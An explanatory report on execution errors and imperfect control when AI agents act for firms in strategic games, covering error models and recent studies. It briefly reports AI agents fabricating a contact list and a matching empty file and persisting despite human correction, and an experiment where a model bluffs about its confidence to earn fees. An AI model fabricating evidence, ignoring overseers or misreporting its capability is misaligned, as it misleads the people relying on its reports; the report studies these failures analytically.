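# Execution error and imperfect control of AI systems in strategic interactions

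## Games played through AI agents, and what can go wrong between wish and action

An execution error is a difference between the action a player chooses and the action that takes place. Game theorists, who study situations where each party's result depends on what the others do, have long allowed for such errors. The topic now matters more in practice because firms let AI systems make strategic choices for them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the company Pactum that negotiates with Walmart's suppliers within preset limits, and Tesla's Autobidder, which bids in the electricity market for a large battery in South Australia.

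A firm that delegates in this way is the principal, and the AI system that acts for it is the agent. The principal has imperfect control when it cannot ensure that the agent takes the action the principal wants. The agent may have a misspecified objective, meaning a goal or instruction that differs from the principal's wishes, so that even faultless work gives the wrong result. Or the agent may have the right goal but fail to carry out its choice.

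### A game in one table

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about in that outcome, and higher is better. A strategy can be a definite action ("take the motorway") or a set of probabilities over actions, in which case players compare average payoffs.

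*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses the example of two autonomous cars. Each car can take the autobahn, for a payoff of 6, or a beachfront road, for a payoff of 2. If both take the same road, they slow each other down, which reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. In each cell below, the first number is the first car's payoff.

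| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the second car takes the autobahn, the first car gets 3 by taking it too and 2 by taking the beachfront. If the second car takes the beachfront, the first gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn is therefore the first car's best response in both cases, and the same is true for the second car. Both cars taking the autobahn is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. The cars would average 4 instead of 3 if one of them took the beachfront, but that car would get only 2.

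Some games have several equilibria. Sourbut (2024) imagines two bands of hunter-gatherers who share their food, in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, a blog post that accompanies the paper. If both gather fruit, each scores 2. If both hunt, they catch a mammoth and each scores 10. If only one hunts, it catches nothing and each scores 1. Each band does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting and both gathering are equilibria, and a band's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

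### Two ways for a car to take the wrong road

A delegation game includes both the agents that act and the principals they act for, such as AI drivers and their passengers. It has two payoff tables over the same actions. The agents act on one, and the principals judge the result by the other. If the tables match and the agents play well, the result is much the same as if the principals had played the game themselves.

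In the first failure that Sourbut and colleagues describe, a car takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the scenic route. As an invented example, suppose the first passenger values the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2, while the second passenger's values and the congestion costs are the same as in the table above. A car with the first passenger's real preferences would take the beachfront whatever the other car did. The second car would have the autobahn to itself, and both passengers would get 6. With the wrong objective, the first car joins the second on the autobahn. Its passenger gets −1, and the second passenger gets 3 instead of 6, although the second car made no error.

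In the second failure, a car has the right objective but takes the beachfront because it cannot calculate the best route accurately. If both passengers again share their cars' payoffs and the other car takes the autobahn, the miscalculation lowers the payoff of the car's own passenger from 3 to 2 and raises the other passenger's by three. One side's error can therefore benefit the other, which then has little reason to help prevent it.

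### From wish to effect

Between the passenger's wish and its effect on other road users, a journey can go wrong in five places.

| Where it fails | What happens | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The car minimises travel time, but the passenger wanted the sea view | Misspecified objective |
| Beliefs | The car's traffic data show a jammed autobahn as clear | False belief |
| Choice | The data are right, but the car adds up the times wrongly | Bad choice |
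| Execution | The car selects the autobahn and misses the slip road | Execution error |
| What others perceive | The car takes the autobahn, and the other car registers it as heading for the beach | Perception error |

Strictly, only the missed slip road is an execution error, because the executed action (beachfront) differs from the intended one (autobahn) and the difference serves none of the agent's objectives. The second condition excludes deliberate deviations that look like accidents. The psychologist James Reason made similar distinctions for people. In his scheme, as *OntoPret* (2025) summarises it, slips are faults of execution, lapses are failures of memory, mistakes are flaws of planning or judgment, and violations are intentional.

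When the car acts on a false belief or makes a bad choice, it still pursues the right goal and does exactly what it decided to do, so the failure is neither a misspecified objective nor an execution error. With a configuration error, by contrast, somebody makes a mistake once, such as ticking the wrong box when setting up the car, and the car then carries it out exactly on every trip. From outside, this looks like a misspecified objective.

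Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a comparable chain for investigating accidents: observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They treat unclear tasks and badly specified rewards separately, as features of the situation or of the system's design. Their worked example is a coding assistant adding payments to a web application. It might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscriptions need recurring bills, or build its own card form when a safer one is available. Their example of an execution failure is leaving out proper error handling while writing the code. This is a looser use of "execution" than the table's, because an assistant that never planned any error handling has carried out its plan faithfully. They stress that such categories sort observable faults and don't imply a human-like mind. The terms "belief",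 "choice" and "intention" don't imply one here either.

### Which link breaks most often

At least one study has directly applied the narrow definition. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, and compared their play with published runs by language-model agents. They counted an execution error only when the actual input deviated from the intended operation, as when someone clicked just outside a button. They confirmed 136 such errors in 144 successful human runs, about one per thousand actions, and the players corrected all but two. The researchers confirmed seven in 119 successful runs by language models with supporting software.

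By contrast, Liu and colleagues found more false beliefs about the rules among the models (593) than among the people (15). Part of that gap may exist because the models write their conclusions down, while people leave many unspoken. Both sets contain only successful runs, so we can learn little from the counts about slips serious enough to make a run fail.

Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, and sorted 6,967 mistakes by type. Invalid actions were the most common type, but most of them resulted from an earlier mistake. The mistakes that started failures were mainly in reasoning and planning, and one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Simply counting invalid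 actions would therefore overstate how many failures began in execution.

Errors may be especially likely in the step from belief to choice. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four language models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explain each order in writing. The models named 84–88% of the hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, typically within a week of onset. Two of the four still had higher total costs than a fixed reordering rule that ignores every warning sign. Some responses were too small and too late, while others cost more than the losses they prevented.

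Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found the same weakness in three open-weight models that repeatedly played 2×2 games like the one above against an opponent with fixed habits. They trained a simple decoder to read an estimate of those habits from each model's internal state. A best response to that estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. A decoder can find information that the model never uses as a belief, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models failed to act on their beliefs. But the pattern also held for the estimates that the models gave in words.

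*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses the name "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model works out the right action and then takes another. Whether such a case is an execution error depends on what counts as the intended action. If an agent's reasoning ends with a decision to order 40 units but the order form reads 14, that is an execution error, because the executed action differs from the chosen one. If the agent correctly identifies a port delay but then decides on too small an order, the choice itself was bad. Written reasoning does not always show which of these happened because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

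### Words that authors use differently

Sourbut and colleagues split control into alignment (how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's) and capability (how well the agent pursues its own preferences). They measure capability by the share of the achievable payoff that the agent gets, whatever the cause of the shortfall. A car that miscalculates its route and a car that misses its turn both count as less capable. This measure is convenient for calculating what the principal loses, but too coarse for deciding what to repair, since a better route planner won't fix the steering. They use ε for the share of payoff the agent forgoes, whereas here ε is the error rate, the probability that the executed action differs from the intended one.

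*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a harmful output a "mistake" if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. This definition covers errors caused by false beliefs as well as many slips, and the paper mainly proposes to reduce them by making systems more capable.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and applies the label "alignment issue" to any case where a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, for instance when it recognises that a task needs an external tool and doesn't call one. The label fits poorly, because a wrong goal would be unlikely to disappear with a little more reasoning. In one model family, knowing without acting was about 43 percentage points more common than the reverse, but the difference was only 2 points in the version that reasons before it answers.

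Another proposal sorts errors by consistency. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, which it equates with consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, which it compares to industrial accidents. This will often match the division between objective and execution, but execution errors can also be consistent, as when a steering fault always pulls a car to the left. Sobotka and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models, which favoured certain action letters regardless of what the letters stood for.

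The most misleading term for this report's purposes is Reid and colleagues' "specification-execution gap". They use it for cases where a running agent interprets its instruction differently from how its principal meant it. Where several organisations share a set of rules, the term also covers an agent's misreading of what its principal has committed to under those rules. Very little of this is execution error in the narrow sense. An ambiguous instruction is a misspecified objective, and an agent that misreads a clear instruction has a false belief about what its principal wants.

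### Why the other players matter

When a robot fails in an empty warehouse, its owner loses only what it breaks. In a game, the other players also adjust to errors, and they can do so before any error occurs.

Suppose the two bands in Sourbut's example send robots with orders to gather, but the other band's robot malfunctions and hunts with probability ε. Gathering then pays 2 − ε on average, and hunting pays 1 + 9ε. Once ε exceeds 0.1, hunting is the better reply, even though the other band doesn't intend to hunt. If both robots have orders to hunt, the other robot would have to fail more than nine times in ten before gathering paid better. In the car game, no error rate changes the best reply, because the autobahn pays more whichever road the other player takes. The effect of an expected error thus depends on the payoffs as well as on its probability. In an extreme case, Sourbut and colleagues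 prove that for any shortfall from best responses, however small, there is a game in which exact play gives every player its ideal payoff but slightly inexact play can reduce the average almost to the minimum. They add that in many games small errors do far less damage.

Players also react to errors they see, but they see only the executed action. They have to guess whether it was a slip, a policy or a misunderstanding, and they may not be able to tell from behaviour alone. They can also misperceive the action itself. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations' agents can exchange a correctly completed form and still attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised".

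They also recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

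In that case, a person could eventually step in and stop the search, but intervening is harder when agents act between organisations. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed its principal to a deal with another firm, the principal cannot reverse it alone. It needs the other firm's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the courts, all of which work far more slowly than the agents do.

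## Choosing a model of the execution error

Suppose a purchasing agent decides to order 40 units, but the supplier receives an order for 400. To estimate the principal's losses from such errors, or work out how the supplier should prepare for them, an analyst needs an error model, which gives the probability of each executed action for each intended one. There are at least five to choose from. Two models with the same error rate can still imply very different losses because they assign different probabilities to the actions the agent might take by mistake.

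### A fixed error rate

The simplest model has one parameter, the error rate ε. The agent carries out its intended action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. If n actions are available, each unintended action has probability ε/(n − 1). With two actions, an error always produces the other action, as with the hunter-gatherers' malfunctioning robot.

Reinhard Selten made such errors a standard tool of game theory in 1975, when he described them as trembles of a player's hand. He let their probability ε shrink towards zero to rule out equilibria that depend on nobody ever making an error. Someone modelling a real agent instead sets ε to the agent's observed error rate.

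That rate needs a careful definition, because a random draw can land on the intended action. If the draw is among three equally likely actions, a 15% chance of a draw gives an error rate of only 10%. In a game with several moves, ε should normally apply to each move, because a slip tends to change one move rather than the whole plan. Even at 1% per move, a negotiation of 100 moves has a 63% chance of at least one error.

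A fixed error rate suits faults whose causes are unrelated to the payoffs, such as a dropped message or a click that lands on the neighbouring button. The wrong actions don't have to be equally likely. The language models that Sobotka and colleagues tested, for instance, favoured certain letters. A table with a separate probability for each pair of intended and executed actions can represent this bias, but for n actions it needs n(n − 1) numbers instead of one.

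### Errors that become rarer as they cost more

Many systems have stronger safeguards against serious mistakes than against minor ones. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) reflects this by requiring that if one action has a lower payoff than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. Here ε is a ratio, not the error rate. With ε = 0.1, the second-best action is at most a tenth as likely as the best, and the third-best at most a hundredth. The bound depends only on how the actions rank, so it is the same whether the worse action loses one dollar or a million.

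Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response model also takes the size of the loss into account. Its most common version is the logit formula:

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

Here u(a) is the average payoff of action a, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. An action whose average payoff is d below that of the best action is e^(−λd) times as likely to be chosen. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's average payoffs include the effect of the other players' errors, so if one player makes more errors, everyone's play can change.

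The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff. If an analyst switches from dollars to cents, λ must fall by a factor of 100 to give the same behaviour. For the same reason, a λ estimated in a test with small stakes may be a poor guide to an agent that handles large contracts.

Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, use a looser condition. They study attackers who choose among guarded targets, and require only that an attacker picks each target that is worse than the best by more than δ with a probability below ε. They leave the exact formula open because the noise may come from poor information, limited computing power or something else. The logit formula satisfies their condition if λ is at least ln(1/ε)/δ. For example, if λ is 2.3, each target that is worse than the best by more than 2 has a probability below 1%.

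It is debatable whether the logit formula describes execution errors, because a slip of the finger does not depend on the payoffs. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) estimates the skill of darts players and baseball pitchers, using the logit formula for the choice of target and a separate error distribution for the throw. In the five-link chain from wish to effect, the logit formula mostly describes bad choices. It fits execution errors only where something in the system reacts to the stakes, such as a confirmation step for orders above a certain value.

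The same division works for agents that choose from a menu. The probability that the agent executes action b is the sum, over all actions a, of the probability that it chooses a times the probability that a turns into b. The first probability can come from the logit formula and the second from a fixed error rate.

### Planning for the worst replacement

Sometimes an analyst knows roughly how often an agent fails but not what it does when it fails. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, handle this by assuming the worst. With probability α, an imaginary adversary takes over and picks the most harmful action. The resulting behaviour is

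(1 − α)π + απ̄,

where π stands for the agent's own probabilities over actions and π̄ for the adversary's.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best achievable value as (1 − α) × the value of the best action + α × the value of the worst, where α is the probability of an error (ρ in the paper). If the surroundings do not react to the errors and the true error rate is no higher than α, the average result cannot fall below this value, whatever form the errors take. The paper's examples of causes include failing robot actuators and patients who refuse, forget or overdose on the medicine that a system recommends.

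In a single decision, the adversary contributes the same amount to the expected payoff whichever action the agent intends, so errors don't change the best intention. Over several steps, errors can change it. Suppose one path leads to a choice between payoffs of 10 and −100, and another to a choice between 9 and 0. An agent that never errs should take the first path. If the adversary makes the final choice with probability α, the first path is worth 10 − 110α and the second 9 − 9α, so the second is better once α exceeds about 1%.

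For continuous actions such as steering or applying force, Tessler and colleagues also define a version in which the adversary shifts every action a little. The executed action is the weighted average (1 − α)a + αā of the intended action a and the adversary's action ā. They compare full replacement to a sudden push, and the weighted average to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than its designers assumed.

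Another option is to limit the size of the error without specifying how likely each error is. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (Yin, Jain and colleagues, 2011) does this for a defender who randomizes which targets to guard, while an attacker watches and then strikes one of them. If the defender intends to cover a target with probability x, the actual probability can be anywhere within α of x, and the attacker's estimate of that actual probability can be off by up to β. The defender plans for the worst combination of these two errors.

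Their two-target example shows how fragile a plan without such margins can be. The defender has one guard. An attack on the first target gives the defender 10 if the guard is there and 0 if not, while an attack on the second gives 0 if the guard is there and −10 if not. The attacker only wants to avoid the guard. If the guard spends half the time at each target, the attacker is indifferent between them and, by the usual convention, attacks the one the defender prefers. The defender then averages 5. But if coverage of the second target drops even slightly, the attacker switches to it and the defender averages about −5.

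If the attacker's impression can be off by 0.1, the defender's best split is about 40% and 60%, which guarantees nearly 4. With an execution error of the same size, that split guarantees only about 3, because it still steers the attacker to the first target but the guard may be there only 30% of the time. A perception error affects only what the attacker believes, while an execution error also changes how often each target is guarded.

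In random games with 80 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, Yin and colleagues found that a plan designed for perfect execution and observation was worth 2.9 on average under those conditions. With errors of at most 0.01 in both coverage and observation, its worst-case value was −7.0. In that worst case, every error falls where it does the most damage. Ordinary accidents don't follow that pattern, so they should usually do much less harm.

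### The same error rate in three models

The purchasing agent example shows how much these models can differ. Suppose the right order, 40 units, is worth 10 to the principal, an order for 30 is worth 8, and an order for 400 is worth 0. The agent always intends to order 40 but places one of the other two orders 10% of the time. In the logit model, a λ of about 1.1 produces that error rate.

| Error model | 40 units (worth 10) | 30 units (worth 8) | 400 units (worth 0) | Average payoff |
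|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate | 90% | 5% | 5% | 9.4 |
| Logit | 90% | 10% | 0.0015% | 9.8 |
| Worst-case replacement | 90% | 0% | 10% | 9.0 |

Errors thus reduce the principal's average payoff by 0.6, 0.2 or 1.0, a fivefold range at the same error rate. The gap widens if the goods are perishable and the large order is worth −90. The average payoff then falls to 4.9 with a fixed error rate and to 0 with worst-case replacement, but stays at 9.8 in the logit model, where the large order hardly ever happens. This is a good reason to distrust the logit model here, because an extra zero is an easy slip to make however large the principal's loss.

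The models also give different error rates when the payoffs change. If an order for 30 units were worth 9.8, the error rate in the logit model with the same λ would rise from 10% to about 45%, although the average loss would fall to 0.09. In the other two models, the rate would stay at 10%. An analyst who can vary the payoffs in a test can therefore distinguish the logit model from the other two.

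The supplier's best preparation also depends on the model. If extra stock is worth holding only when the large order has at least a 3% chance, the supplier should hold it under a fixed error rate but not under the logit model. Under worst-case replacement, the answer depends on whose worst case is used. The principal fears the order for 400, but the supplier may welcome that order and fear the order for 30. If each plans for its own worst case, they prepare for two errors that cannot both happen.

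Mutzari and colleagues regard worst-case analysis as poorly defined for games in which several defenders face one attacker, because what is worst for one defender may be good for another. They use their probabilistic condition instead. Worst-case replacement is most useful for a single principal that wants a safety margin, and much less useful for predicting what several parties will do.

### Noise around a continuous target

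In darts there is no short list of wrong actions. The dart lands near the target, and small misses are more common than large ones. The usual model adds a random error to the target:

executed action = t + e, with e drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution around zero.

If R(a) is the payoff of executing action a, the expected payoff of aiming at t is the average of R(t + e) over the execution error e. The best target is often not the action with the highest payoff, because the average also depends on the payoffs of nearby actions.

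In an invented example, a contract pays the operator of a large battery 120 for delivering at least 100 units of power, and each unit costs 1 to deliver. With perfect control, the agent should aim for exactly 100 and earn 20. If the output instead varies around the target with a standard deviation of 2, an agent that still aims for 100 falls short half the time and loses 40 on average. Aiming for 105 earns about 14 on average. Most of the drop from 20 to -40 therefore comes from ignoring the error, since changing the target recovers about 54 of the 60 lost.

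Nieves-Rivera and Archibald criticise two common simplifications. The first is to assume that the error has the same spread in every direction, as earlier methods for estimating skill did, so that one number describes it. A dart thrower may miss more vertically than horizontally, and fully describing a normal error in two dimensions takes three numbers (two spreads and a correlation). A billiards shot has five dimensions, each with its own scale. The second simplification is to assume that the error stays constant over time, although players tire within a match and change over a career.

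The normal distribution suits execution errors in motors, valves and robot arms, but it describes errors in text poorly. An agent that mistypes 40 is more likely to produce 14 or 400 than 41, whereas a normal distribution centred on 40 would make 41 the most likely of the three.

### Errors that persist

In all the models so far, an error may have no effect beyond the action it spoils. But a patrol officer who misses a train also misses the stops that depend on it. *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Jiang, Yin and colleagues, 2013) represents this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. Each state s is a place and a time, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. One of the possible next states is the intended one, and the others are errors.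 The next decision starts from the state the officer actually reaches.

In their small worked example, there are two locations and three points in time. Staying put always works, while moving to the other location succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the patrol where it was. Suppose the plan is to move at once and then stay. If the officer has no instructions for a failed move, the patrol ends at the second location with probability 0.9. Instructions to try again raise this probability to 0.99, even though the error rate of each move is the same.

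On a longer schedule, whether an error's effects persist can matter more than the error rate. A patrol of ten operations, each with a 5% chance of delay, completes 9.5 operations on average if a delay spoils only the operation it occurs in, but 7.6 if the first delay ends the patrol.

Jiang and colleagues developed their model for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. In trials by the sheriff's department, arrests, citations and emergencies interrupted many planned patrols, and officers often abandoned the rest of the schedule. Jiang and colleagues simulated six patrol units on one line, using real timetables and passenger counts. With a 5% chance of a ten-minute delay per operation, abandoning the schedule earned 73.5% as much revenue as a plan with instructions for every delay. As the chance of delay rose from 0 to 25%, revenue fell by 75% if delayed patrols abandoned the schedule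 and by less than 5% if they had such instructions.

Much of this loss came from the passengers' response. Tickets cost $1.50 and the fine was $100, and the simulated riders dodged the fare once their expected fine fell more than 20 cents below the ticket price, which happens when the chance of an inspection drops below 1.3%. An efficient schedule avoids inspecting riders much more often than that, so a small loss of coverage can push many of them below the threshold at once. At a 5% chance of delay, the share of fare dodgers rose from 11% to 74% if patrols gave up, but barely changed with the better plan. *Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, a journal article with a case study on a real transit system, calls fixed schedules useless when fare evaders interrupt them this often.

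Delays also reduced revenue less when there were more staff. With the better plan, a 25% chance of delay cut revenue by 13% for three units but by only 0.4% for nine.

This model is the natural choice for software agents on long tasks, where one error can leave a wrong file or a false note that misleads every later step. Rahman and colleagues' finding that one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong also supports this choice. The model requires a lot of data, because the analyst must estimate what happens after an error in each state, and the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents that coordinate.

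### What fits language-model agents

There is little evidence on language models, and the most direct test covers only one. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had gpt-oss-120b play the first round of a two-round game with a simulated user. The model learned whether its chance of success at a task was 85% or 15%, then reported one of these two numbers to the user. It earned a fee if the user handed it the task, whether or not the model succeeded. The prompt instructed the model to maximise its fees over both rounds and stated that its report need not be true.

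Before reporting, the agent had to write down the fee it expected in this round and in the next for each of the two possible reports. The researchers added the two fees for each report, weighting the rounds as the prompt prescribed. The agent sent the report with the higher total in 95.2% of 2,746 cases. This share rose with the margin between the two totals. In four groups of cases, ordered from the smallest margins to the largest, it was 92.1%, 93.2%, 98.3% and 100%.

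A fixed error rate would have produced about 5% errors in every group. Errors instead became less frequent as the margin grew, which matches the logit model's prediction, at least in direction. This pattern also suggests that the errors came from the agent's arithmetic. The agent had to weight and add its numbers, and a small mistake in the sum can reverse a close comparison but not a clear one. If so, these were mostly bad choices, not execution errors. Pure slips, in which the agent settles on one report and sends the other, should not depend on the margin. The group with the largest margins contained almost no errors of any kind, so slips were probably rare in every group.

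Arghal and colleagues note three limits on the figure. First, it measures only internal consistency. The agent supplied both the numbers and the decision, so the test checks whether the decision follows from the numbers, not whether the numbers were right. Second, they had to leave out 1,253 cases, nearly a third of the total, because the agent's numbers tied exactly, and these ties were concentrated where the decision made no difference. Third, they could calculate the figure for only one of their prompt formats.

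The last limit is serious, because the agent did much worse in another format. There, it stated how likely the user was to hand over the task after each report, and then chose a report. Its payoff was 18% below that of the best response. The researchers attribute 39% of this loss to wrong beliefs about the user and 61% to the agent's failure to act on the beliefs it had stated. They conclude that the way the agent is asked changes its behaviour. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same language model with another prompt.

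The experiment also shows how easily an analyst can mistake a false belief for noise. In some settings, game theory predicts that the agent should claim high confidence on every hard task, but it did so on only 71.6% of them. An analyst who knew only this might fit an execution error rate of 28%. But the agent underestimated how readily the user would hand over tasks and how well its reputation would survive a failure. Across settings, its bluffing correlated closely with the payoffs it stated (0.76) but not with the best response to the real game (0.02), so more reliable execution would not have changed its confidence reports.

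The logit formula for the choice, plus a small fixed rate for slips, is a reasonable starting point for modeling a single decision by a language-model agent. Liu, Warrier and colleagues' counts from video games support a low slip rate. For long tasks, the error model should allow errors to persist.

### Who knows about the errors, and whether they coincide

Every formula's predictions depend on three further assumptions. One is whether the agent knows its own error rate. The battery agent earns 14 if it knows how much its output varies and loses 40 if it believes its output is exact. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that learning algorithms differ in whether they adapt to having their actions altered.

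The analyst must also decide what the other parties know. The simulated metro riders responded to how often inspections actually took place, so every abandoned patrol affected their behavior. A supplier who has never heard of the purchasing agent's slips will ship 400 units, while one who knows the error model can judge whether the order is likely to be a slip. Suppose the principal wants 400 units in one order out of a hundred and 40 in the rest. With a fixed error rate of 10%, spread evenly over the wrong orders, about 85% of the orders for 400 are slips, so it is worth calling to check. If the logit model is right, nearly all the orders for 400 are genuine.

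The remaining choice is whether to treat errors as independent across agents. Yin and colleagues treat the errors at different targets as independent, and Jiang and colleagues do the same for different patrol units. Independence is plausible for police officers in different stations, but less so for copies of one language model, which may all misread the same confusing form in the same way. The choice matters most when one agent backs up another, as when a second patrol covers for one delayed by an emergency. If two units each fail 5% of the time, both fail together in 0.25% of cases when their failures are independent, and in 5% when a shared fault causes every failure.

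## Working out how errors change a single encounter

To work out how errors change a single encounter, an analyst with an error model first treats the actions in the game's table as intended actions, and replaces each payoff with the average payoff those intentions lead to once errors are included. The analyst then looks for Nash equilibria in the new table in the usual way.

For two players, the new payoff from the intentions a and b is

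ū(a, b) = Σ T₁(a, a′) × T₂(b, b′) × u(a′, b′), where the sum runs over all executed actions a′ and b′.

Here u is the original payoff, and T₁(a, a′) is the probability that the first player executes a′ when intending a. Multiplying T₁ by T₂ assumes that the two players' errors are independent. The examples below have two actions and a fixed error rate. In the logit model, the error probabilities depend on the new payoffs, so the analyst has to solve for both together.

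### An equilibrium that small errors remove

Suppose two firms each have an agent that can approve a rebate or ignore the request. Each firm gets 1 if both agents approve, and nothing otherwise. Both approving is a Nash equilibrium. So is both ignoring, because an agent that approves alone gains nothing. The second equilibrium looks odd because approving weakly dominates ignoring, meaning it never yields less and sometimes yields more.

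With an error rate of 1% for both agents, the table becomes the following. Both firms get the same payoff in every cell.

| | Second agent intends A | Second agent intends B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent intends A** | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| **First agent intends B** | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

If the second agent intends to ignore the request, it will still approve by accident one time in a hundred. The first agent's expected payoff is then 0.0099 if it intends A and 0.0001 if it intends B, so both ignoring is no longer an equilibrium. When both agents have error rate ε, the advantage of intending A here is ε(1 − 2ε), which is positive for every rate between 0 and 1/2.

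Selten introduced trembles for this test. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy remains a best response along some sequence of trembles by the others that shrinks to zero. The equilibrium in which both players approve passes, but the one in which both ignore does not. In a 2×2 game, the equilibria that pass are exactly those in which nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy. The hunter-gatherers' two equilibria both pass, because a band that switches alone loses a fixed amount, which a small enough chance of error can't offset.

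For real agents, the size of the incentive matters as well as its sign. At a 1% error rate, an agent gains only 0.0098 by intending A when the other intends B. If approving takes staff time worth 0.01, both ignoring is an equilibrium again. The refinement is a good way to check whether an equilibrium depends on perfect execution, but it's a weak prediction of what two agents with small error rates will do.

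### Why a partner's errors matter more than one's own

Errors can also remove an equilibrium that both players would like to keep. This can happen in a stag hunt, which is what game theorists call games like the hunter-gatherers'. Suppose two firms' agents each choose between cooperating, by reserving space on a shared ship, and playing safe, by sending their goods separately. If both reserve, each firm gets 4. If only one reserves, its firm gets 0. A firm whose agent sends its goods separately gets 3 whatever the other agent does.

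Suppose the partner's agent intends to cooperate but fails to with probability ε₂. Executed cooperation then pays 4(1 − ε₂) on average, against 3 for the safe action, so cooperation is better only if ε₂ is below 1/4. The agent's own error rate, ε₁, works differently. An agent that errs gets the other action's payoff by mistake, whichever of the two it intended. The whole advantage of intending to cooperate is therefore

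(1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 4ε₂).

An ε₁ below 1/2 shrinks the advantage without changing its sign. An agent that fails 20% of the time should still try to cooperate with a partner that fails 10% of the time, but a flawless agent shouldn't try to cooperate with a partner that fails 30% of the time. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if both rates are below 1/4.

The full transformation, with the same error rate for both agents, shows what happens on each side of the threshold. The payoffs are the first firm's.

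| Intended actions | No errors | 10% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3.54 | 2.86 |
| First plays safe, partner cooperates | 3 | 3.06 | 2.94 |
| Both play safe | 3 | 2.74 | 2.46 |
| First cooperates, partner plays safe | 0 | 0.66 | 1.74 |

At a shared error rate of 10%, both cooperating and both playing safe are still equilibria. At 30%, the safe action gives each agent a higher payoff whatever its partner intends, although both firms would be better off if both agents intended to cooperate. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma for every shared error rate between 1/4 and 1/2. In this range, trust between the firms no longer lets them settle on cooperation, as it can in the original game.

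When both agents intend to cooperate, making one firm's agent more reliable benefits the partner more than the firm itself. A small reduction in ε₁ raises the firm's own payoff by 1 − 4ε₂ per unit and the partner's by 4(1 − ε₂), so if the partner's agent never errs, four fifths of the benefit goes to the partner. Suppose both agents fail 10% of the time and one firm can halve its agent's rate to 5%. Its own payoff rises by 0.03 and its partner's by 0.18. If the upgrade costs 0.1, the firm won't buy it, even though the combined gain before that cost is 0.21, but the partner would benefit from paying for it.

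A firm has a stronger private reason to improve its agent when the agent's failure rate is above the threshold for cooperation. If an agent fails 30% of the time and its partner's agent never fails, the partner will play safe, and the unreliable agent's firm can get no more than 2.1. At a 20% failure rate, cooperation becomes possible and would give that firm 3.8. But both playing safe remains an equilibrium, and in that case the upgrade raises the firm's payoff only to 2.4. The partner also won't change its plans until it learns of the upgrade.

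### When players don't know about the errors, or share them

The new table predicts what players intend only if they know about the errors. *Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) makes the same distinction for agents that receive a distorted payoff table over a faulty communication channel. If the designers foresaw the fault, the agents can treat every message as uncertain and plan accordingly; otherwise they choose by the distorted payoffs but receive the real ones. In the terms used here, agents misled in this way hold a false belief about the game, but the distinction also applies to execution errors, which players may or may not know about. When players don't know about them, the analyst should find the intended actions in the original table and then read the results from the new one.

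In the stag hunt, players can do better when they don't know how often their agents err. At a 30% error rate, two firms that believe their agents are perfect will both intend to cooperate, and their payoffs will average 2.86. Two firms that know the true rate will both play safe and average 2.46. Publishing an agent's error rate is usually advisable, but here it would lower each firm's average payoff by 0.4.

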